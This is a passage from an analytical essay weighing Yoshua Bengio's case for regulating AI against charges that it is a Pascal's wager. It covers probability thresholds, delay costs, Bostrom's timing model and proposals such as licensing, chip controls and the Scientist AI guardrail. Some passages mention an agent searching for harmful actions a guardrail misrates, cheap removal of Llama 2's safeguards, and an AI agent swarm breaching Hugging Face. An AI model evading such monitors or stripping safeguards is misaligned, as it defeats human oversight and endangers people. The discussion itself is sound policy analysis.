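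Bengio also wants AI developed more slowly and safely, not abandoned, so the rival risk is only the extra danger during the delay. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, humanity would last 87,000 years if it faced only natural hazards. That implies a yearly extinction risk of roughly 1 in 87,000, so a ten-year delay would add about 0.01 percentage points. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics would add more, but they count against delay only if AI would prevent them. The rival possibility is harder to dismiss for a particular measure, since a badly designed restriction could increase the risk from AI.

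### How much depends on the number

People deal with probabilities of 5%, or even 1%, in everyday life. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, points out that about 1% of people have red hair, and that nobody developing malaria vaccines or sodium-ion batteries would put the chance that their work will kill everyone as high as 1%. The essay also explains why it is risky to rely on odds such as one in a sextillion. Estimates contain errors, and people who choose whatever looks best tend to choose the option they have overrated most. An error of one in a million hardly affects an estimate of 1%, but it is far larger than an estimate of one in a sextillion.

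In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this kind of argument is dangerous even when the stakes are finite. With billions of lives at risk, a 1% probability would imply that governments should raise spending by orders of magnitude and consider stopping AI development. If the true probability were 0.01%, the expected deaths would be 800,000 rather than 80 million. They think no forecaster can tell which figure is right, so policy for the whole world would be based on a guess.

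Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that there isn't enough evidence about the probability is serious, but it differs from the objection to Pascal. Pascal's conclusion is the same at every probability above zero. In Bengio's argument, a hundredfold change in the probability changes the expected loss a hundredfold, so evidence matters a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't discuss how much the drastic measures would reduce the risk.

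On his blog *Reflective Altruism*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) extends the complaint about evidence to what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone gives a bold claim a probability of 1% without new evidence and then relies on the high stakes to justify action. As an example of a bold claim, he suggests that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, which he would give a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. He argues that most bold claims about the distant future must have very low probabilities, because they contradict one another and cannot all be likely. Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers he criticises, replies that people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad cannot treat his own starting point as the default.

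Thorstad's objection is most damaging to arguments that depend on vast future populations. He also doubts the evidence for a large near-term risk from AI is good, and repeating the 5% figure would not address that doubt.

### When a speculative danger deserves a hearing

In 2008 the German chemist Otto Rössler sued CERN, the European physics laboratory, because he feared that its new Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists considered this extremely unlikely, but Leben notes that none called it impossible. If any chance of destroying the Earth were enough to forbid an activity, the collider could never have run. Leben therefore requires a danger to pass a "plausibility threshold". He thinks AI passes it and the black hole may not.

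Bengio gives no figure for the threshold, but he can distinguish AI from the collider without one. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without destroying it. Nobody has comparable evidence that superhuman AI would be safe. The collider is therefore a poor precedent for dismissing Bengio's argument, and it shows that scientists can sometimes meet the burden of proof he wants to impose.

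The philosopher Huw Price defends a similar burden of proof without relying on any estimate of the risk from AI. His principle, "big bang, low bar", is that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, compares emergency rooms, where doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that could kill everyone, Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk.

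Price wrote mainly against a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed warnings of AI catastrophe as fearmongering, and his principle is a good reason not to dismiss them. It does not settle how much governments should spend or what they should forbid. It also needs a limit on how low the acceptable probability of disaster can go. If that probability fell in exact proportion as the number of lives at stake rose, a standard of 1 in 10 million for a plane carrying 150 people would become about 1 in 500 trillion for 8 billion people. No one could show that a new technology meets such a standard, and a critic could block anything by inventing a large enough disaster.

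### A risk of one in a million

Someone who puts the risk at one in a million won't be persuaded by the reply that 5% is not tiny. The rest of Bengio's case still has some force, because a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If society would spend $10 million to save a life, a programme that halved the risk would be worth up to $40 billion. That could pay for a great deal of research and testing, but a risk that small would not justify halting a technology with large benefits.

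It is debatable whether acting on such odds is fanatical. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, observe that driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death and that wearing a seat belt on such a drive is sensible. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees about the seat belt but argues that this does not show people should make any sacrifice for a single one-in-a-million chance, because they wear seat belts as a habit that reduces a much larger overall risk.

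Bengio sometimes claims more than he defends in his reply to the Pascal comparison. He writes that the danger deserves attention "even if it were a low-probability event", and that extinction needs special attention "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". In the reply, he defends acting on a risk of several percent, but not on any risk however low. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one critic of genetic engineering in the 1970s did want action on any risk. He called for a total ban on recombinant DNA research if there was "even the smallest possibility" that it would create an unstoppable killer bacterium.

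Bengio asks only for attention in these passages, but "infinitesimal" would be a bad policy target. Cutting the risk from one in a million to one in a billion would save about 8,000 lives in expectation, and nobody could check whether a policy had achieved that reduction. A figure such as Price's would be easier to defend.

### How to treat tiny probabilities

One way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, as Bradley Monton proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. Earlier writers suggested cut-offs of 1 in 10,000 (Buffon, who took it from a 56-year-old's chance of dying on a given day), 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) and 1 in a million (Borel). Monton's is far lower, at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The probability in Bostrom's mugger case is just below that, so it would count as zero, but the probability in Balfour's case of the stranger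 in the pub is just above it and would not.

The effect of any cut-off also depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Kosonen points out that extinction by an asteroid on 4 January 2055 would fall below most cut-offs, while extinction by a pandemic this century would not. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) raises the related problem that in some lotteries every outcome is improbable. If a billion tickets each have an equal chance of winning, someone who ignores every one-in-a-billion outcome has nothing left to consider. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek would instead let people ignore outlandish possibilities, such as a magic spell that saves a quadrillion people in another dimension. An AI catastrophe requires no magic, so this rule would probably not exclude it.

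Another option is to accept that tiny probabilities can dominate, a view philosophers call fanaticism. As Tarsney defines it, for any good outcome and any probability above zero, there is some better outcome that one should prefer at that probability to having the first for certain. Hayden Wilkinson defends the view in "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022), and one of his arguments proceeds by small steps. Suppose you would always accept a 1% proportional cut in your chance of winning in exchange for a vastly larger prize. Starting from a certain win, about 3,700 such trades would leave you with a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance. To avoid that, you must at some point refuse a trade that barely lowers your chance, however large the new prize.

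The remaining option is to cap the value of outcomes, so that the mugger's offers eventually stop improving. But once an outcome is close to the cap, saving another billion lives adds almost nothing to its value.

Bengio does not need to settle this dispute if the probability of catastrophe is at least 1%, which is far above every proposed cut-off for ignoring small probabilities. Ordinary expected value treats a 1% chance of catastrophe as a large risk without relying on fanaticism, and a cap on the value of outcomes would not affect the calculation if it were high enough to count 8 billion deaths in full.

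### One programme and one donor

Even if the probability of catastrophe is 5%, one person may be able to change it only by a tiny amount. An AI safety worker who read *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* offered this as the best version of the charge that the argument is a Pascal's wager. Suppose a government programme lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a single donor lowers it by one part in a billion, at the following costs.

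| | Cost | Reduction in risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government programme | $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | $1,250 |
| One donor | $10,000 | 1 in a billion | 8 | $1,250 |

The programme and the donation are equally good uses of money by expected loss. But if both the government and the donor ignore probabilities below one in a million, the government should go ahead and the donor should keep her $10,000. A million such donors would achieve the same as the programme, yet if they all applied the cut-off, none of them would give. Kosonen compares them to a set of asteroid defences that would each probably fail but together would almost certainly work. She suggests that people should ask whether the group has a reasonable chance of success. A commenter on the summary objects that a donor can't choose the group's chances because she doesn't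 control what the others do. This is a fair criticism of Kosonen's solution, but the problem it is meant to solve only arises for donors who ignore small probabilities.

In practice, whether a donor should fund AI safety depends on the disputed risk of extinction, and on whether the work makes AI safer or merely speeds it up. Kosonen estimates, conservatively in her view, that spending $10,000 on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion. That would save an expected 0.8 lives among people now alive, while the same sum would save 2.5 lives through the Against Malaria Foundation. But she assumes a risk of only 0.1% over the next century. If the risk were 5% and the money reduced it by the same proportion, the gift would save an expected 40 lives.

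If she can't tell which, she is in much the same position as Pascal in the alley, with a tiny chance of doing enormous good and an equally plausible chance of doing harm. The charge of Pascal's wager then applies to her and to a government whose law has no detectable effect, but not to a government with good evidence that its programme lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

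## What action the argument supports, and at what cost

A government that accepts Bengio's argument still has to choose what to do. His proposals range from research, which restricts nobody, to a rule barring companies from training a powerful system until they have shown it is safe. The argument may be strong enough to justify the research but far too weak to justify the rule.

### What Bengio has proposed

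Most of the list was already in Bengio's June 2023 FAQ. He asked for much more research on safe AI and on policies that might contain the risk. He wanted governments to license developers, monitor them and audit their systems. Only a few people would have access to the most powerful systems, and ideally a neutral international body would develop them. He pictured a combination of CERN, where many countries share a laboratory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

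Research is justified by almost any standard because it costs little compared with the possible losses, governments can stop it at any time, and it produces the knowledge that makes it worthwhile to wait before taking stronger action. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, argued that when the stakes are high, disagreement among experts is reason enough to do more research. Sceptics can agree, because they would also need research to prove their case. The exception is safety research that also makes AI more powerful, which could raise the risk.

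Monitoring and audits burden companies only modestly, so weighing expected loss supports them even if the probability of catastrophe is fairly low. They also fit the Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle, which covers only cost-effective measures. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for a US Senate forum in December 2023, Bengio pointed out that governments know where uranium is and said they must also know where the most advanced models are.

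The same statement contains his most demanding proposal. A potentially dangerous system should count as "unsafe until proven safe", like a new drug. Developers would need permission before full training as well as before release, and the regulator would hold a one-way off-switch. Weighing expected losses against benefits cannot justify this rule in every case, because an unproven system would be allowed if its likely benefits were large enough. Bengio therefore needs to put the burden of proof on developers and set a risk limit that determines how much proof is enough. In 2023 he asked for systems to be "sufficiently safe" and accepted that perfect safety might never be possible. He went further in his October 2026 letter to AI researchers, writing, "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." No developer could meet a limit of zero, so the 2023 wording is a better basis for a law, but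 it would need a numerical limit.

In his 2024 essay, Bengio wrote that treaties need a common interest, which survival provides, and a way to check compliance. Checking is difficult because AI is mostly software, which is easy to alter and hide. Advanced chips are harder to hide and only a few companies make them, so he suggested chips that run only code approved by a mutually chosen authority. The scheme would fail if someone learned to train powerful AI with far less computing, or stole a finished system, since running one does not require the best chips. A treaty is only as justified as the restrictions it enforces, but it can make them more effective. If one country restricts AI while its rivals carry on, the risk may barely change. Bengio also proposed that governments make AI companies give board seats to independent scientists, civil society and the international community. This is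 a modest step, so even a small reduction in risk would justify it.

The danger had become less hypothetical by the time Bengio addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026. In July, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), a swarm of AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. OpenAI later disclosed the breach. Bengio told the council that developers should have to prove a system's safety to independent experts before training it and again before releasing it. He also wanted licences like those in aviation and medicine, shared reporting of incidents, and compulsory liability insurance. Expected loss is a good argument for insurance, since a premium makes a company pay for risks it now imposes on others. But no insurer could pay for human extinction, and nobody would be left to claim, so insurance is better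 suited to smaller disasters, such as an attack that shuts down a banking system.

Governments were divided. Canada and Germany together gave CAN$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. The president of the European Commission said she would invite the largest AI companies to talks about the pace of their work, while US President Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". In October Bengio wrote that he did not expect enough regulation in time, even though the companies were asking for it.

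### How much limiting access would help

Bengio remarks in the FAQ that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability of catastrophe "by almost as much". He does not show the working, but it is easy to reconstruct. If each of N users independently has a chance q of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

| Chance per user | With a million users | With a thousand users |
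|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in a million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1 in a thousand | almost 100% | 63% |

If the risk per user is one in a million, the restriction cuts the total risk about 630-fold, which fits Bengio's "almost". If it is one in a thousand, the restriction cuts the total risk by little more than a third, because the risk is still high with only a thousand users.

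The calculation also assumes that the danger comes from users. Developers could lose control of a system while still building it, and limiting customers' access would not prevent that. If ten companies each had an independent 5% chance of such an accident, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. Bengio recognizes that a few careless or malicious people are enough to cause a catastrophe. He worries most about a sudden leap in ability that leaves one group of developers holding "something like dynamite", and he wants trained committees to decide what anyone may ask of such a system. Developers therefore need rules of their own, because limiting access protects well against public misuse but does little to prevent accidents during development.

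### The price of delay

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including regulation, because regulating and doing nothing both create risks. He says the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of these risks. They notice what a new technology might take from them more readily than what they would lose without it. He accepts, however, that even a small probability of harm may justify regulation.

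Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers what regulators should do when they cannot assign probabilities. Sometimes knowing the range of outcomes is enough. If a technology costs society $500 million and its benefits lie anywhere between $600 million and $500 billion, banning it would be a mistake. But the range doesn't settle the question when the harms run from nothing to extinction and the benefits are just as uncertain. An article in Lawfare recommends maximin for AI in such conditions, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Sunstein sees the attraction, but warns that removing the worst case may be very costly, rule out possible "miracles" or create new uncertain risks. Stopping superhuman AI could do all three.

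His objection defeats "better safe than sorry", a phrase Bengio uses in the FAQ. Bengio's more careful position is that governments should weigh the pros and cons of each measure and restrict only systems that are not demonstrably safe. The objection is much weaker against that position, but the position depends on someone doing the weighing.

Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, would count delayed cures as a reason not to slow down. Bengio answers that a cure for cancer can come a bit later if the wait makes AI safe. He adds that many accelerationists are rich people or lobbyists who profit from speed. That may be true, but it doesn't help us estimate how many patients would die waiting.

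As an illustration, suppose that a year's delay costs 15 million lives, about a quarter of the deaths in a normal year. Among 8 billion people, the delay saves more lives than it costs only if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than

15 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.19 percentage points

If the risk is 5%, a year's delay has to remove about 4% of it to be worthwhile, which seems achievable. If the risk is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, the delay has to remove half of it. If the risk is 0.1%, a year's delay is not worthwhile, because even removing the whole risk would save only 8 million lives in expectation. Counting future generations makes a delay easier to justify.

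Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes far greater benefits. He compares building superhuman AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since 170,000 people already die every day. If AI could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live another 1,400 years instead of 40. Launching it at once would then give a higher life expectancy than never launching it if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, which holds for any x below about 97%.

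Bengio proposes neither of those options, so Bostrom's results on timing matter more. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, a starting risk of 5% justifies waiting only if safety work cuts the risk by more than about 37% a year. If the risk halves every year, the best delay is about seven months for a starting risk of 5%, and two and a half years for 20%.

These figures overstate the harm of short delays. The model gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. At that lower death rate, some delay is worthwhile at a 5% risk once safety work cuts the risk by about 12% a year.

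In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's model ignores future generations and overlooks what people actually want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom acknowledges that he counts only people now alive. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that this is the correct view. He also doesn't think the paper alone supports any particular policy.

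Bostrom favours a brief pause late in development, when researchers have a finished system to test. This fits Bengio's demand for proof of safety before release, but not his demand for proof before training, when no such system exists. Bostrom also doubts that regulators could write sensible safety criteria precisely enough.

A badly designed delay could even raise the risk. Bostrom lists many ways this might happen. For example, work could move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes, or computing power could build up during the pause and make progress explosive afterwards. Delay also prolongs the other dangers that AI might reduce. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks combined, and tends to raise it otherwise. Bengio responds to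 the fear of falling behind China by arguing that an uncontrolled AI could do harm across borders, so each side has reason to stop the other from making a fatal mistake. This is a good reason to negotiate, but it does not show that a country should stop alone.

### Surveillance, concentrated power and open models

Enforcing limits on AI requires knowing who is building what, and some people fear that governments would collect far too much information. The sceptic in the FAQ imagines cameras around everyone's necks and an AI monitoring every keyboard. Bengio replies that an authoritarian government would make catastrophe more likely, because it has no checks to correct its mistakes. He also notes that democracies already track large flows of money and nuclear material without watching everyone all the time. The comparison is convincing as long as training a powerful system takes a huge data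 centre, which is hard to hide. If a home computer were enough, enforcement would be much more intrusive. Some of Bengio's own proposals would also affect ordinary people, such as mandatory in-person registration for any internet account "providing agency to the user".

Limiting access also gives more power to whoever keeps it. Bengio's proposals changed in response to this problem. In the FAQ he hoped that neutral international organisations would control the most powerful systems. By December 2023 he wanted several government-funded non-profit laboratories that would share information and be located in different liberal democracies. If one of them lost control of its AI, or an authoritarian government seized it, the others could help defend everyone else. But each extra laboratory is another place where an accident could happen, so more laboratories are safer only if their help in an emergency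 outweighs the risk they add.

Bengio finds it "painful" to lose open models, whose code and trained parameters anyone can download. He grants that they may currently do more good than harm, because they let academics study safety. But a developer cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded, and removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 cost only a few hundred dollars. He therefore wants a regulator, not a company's chief executive, to decide whether to release the most powerful models. He would give trusted researchers controlled access to those that are not released.

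Defenders of open models reply that if everyone had powerful AI, the many good systems would defeat the few bad ones. Bengio answers that an attacker can choose a weapon that favours attack, such as a pathogen that spreads while the defenders are still looking for a cure. This is a strong argument against releasing a model that can design such a pathogen. It gives no reason to restrict weaker models, and Bengio does not propose restricting them.

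### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid most of these trade-offs. They want governments to choose policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and are "helpful even if the risk is negligible". They reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk, though they left the argument for that to a later essay. They also say that a government has to justify restrictions to the people who lose something by them, such as access to an open model, and that a forecaster's guess is not enough.

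Several of Bengio's proposals pass this test. He points out that audits, oversight and tests for harm would also reduce discrimination by present systems. Better cybersecurity and earlier detection of pathogens would be useful even if superhuman AI never arrived, and they would strengthen the defences that his estimate of the risk depends on most. These proposals are the best place to start for anyone who distrusts all the probabilities.

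However, their test is too strict to apply to every policy. It gives no weight to preventing catastrophe, so a measure with no other benefit fails however little it costs. The same test would rule out buying a smoke alarm, which is useless in a house that never catches fire. One reader of their essay asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that nobody knows the risk is a reason to consider both the high-risk and low-risk cases.

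Bengio replies that good arguments for the danger should count in policy even without reliable numbers. This supports research and preparation better than it supports a ban. In discussing whether action is justified, his critics Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the people whose freedom a restriction would limit, while Bengio focuses on everyone the companies expose to danger without asking. He told the Security Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all".

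### A possible technical solution

Bengio would have less reason to call for restrictions if someone could build safe superhuman AI. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix for AI's biggest risks* that in January 2026 Bengio said he was "very confident" that AI systems without hidden goals are possible. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem.

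Bengio proposes a system called Scientist AI, which LawZero is developing. Companies now train their models to imitate people and then to please them, and he thinks both steps can create goals that nobody intended. He told 80,000 Hours that he would train on much the same text but label most of it as claims that someone made, and a much smaller part, such as proven theorems, as fact. The system would learn to find the best explanation for all of it and to estimate how likely any statement is to be true. If many people wrote that the Earth is flat, it could infer that they believe this without rating the claim itself as likely.

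Engineers could first use such a system as a guardrail. Before another AI acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if it was too high. Later, engineers could build an agent from the same system by asking it which actions would achieve a user's goal safely. A capable agent might search for harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe. Bengio proposes that the system estimate how reliable each of its answers is and reject the doubtful ones. This helps only if the system can detect its own mistakes, and someone still has to set the probability of harm above which actions are blocked.

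Bengio does not think a safe design would be enough, even if it worked perfectly. Whoever controlled a safe and obedient AI could use it as "a tool of domination", so he gave LawZero a board to help decide whom to work with and how to share the results. No one would have to adopt the design, either. Companies already make money selling agents, and he had warned in the FAQ that a recipe for safe AI does not stop people from ignoring it. In October 2026 he wrote that he had never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control, but that LawZero lacked time and people.

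His optimism can count for or against restrictions. If companies would adopt a safe design voluntarily, the risk without restrictions is lower than he feared, and restrictions achieve less. But requiring companies to wait for a safe design could achieve a great deal if they would not otherwise adopt one. On the illustrative figures above, a three-year delay would lose 45 million lives, but it would save more than that if it removed more than about a ninth of a 5% risk of extinction.
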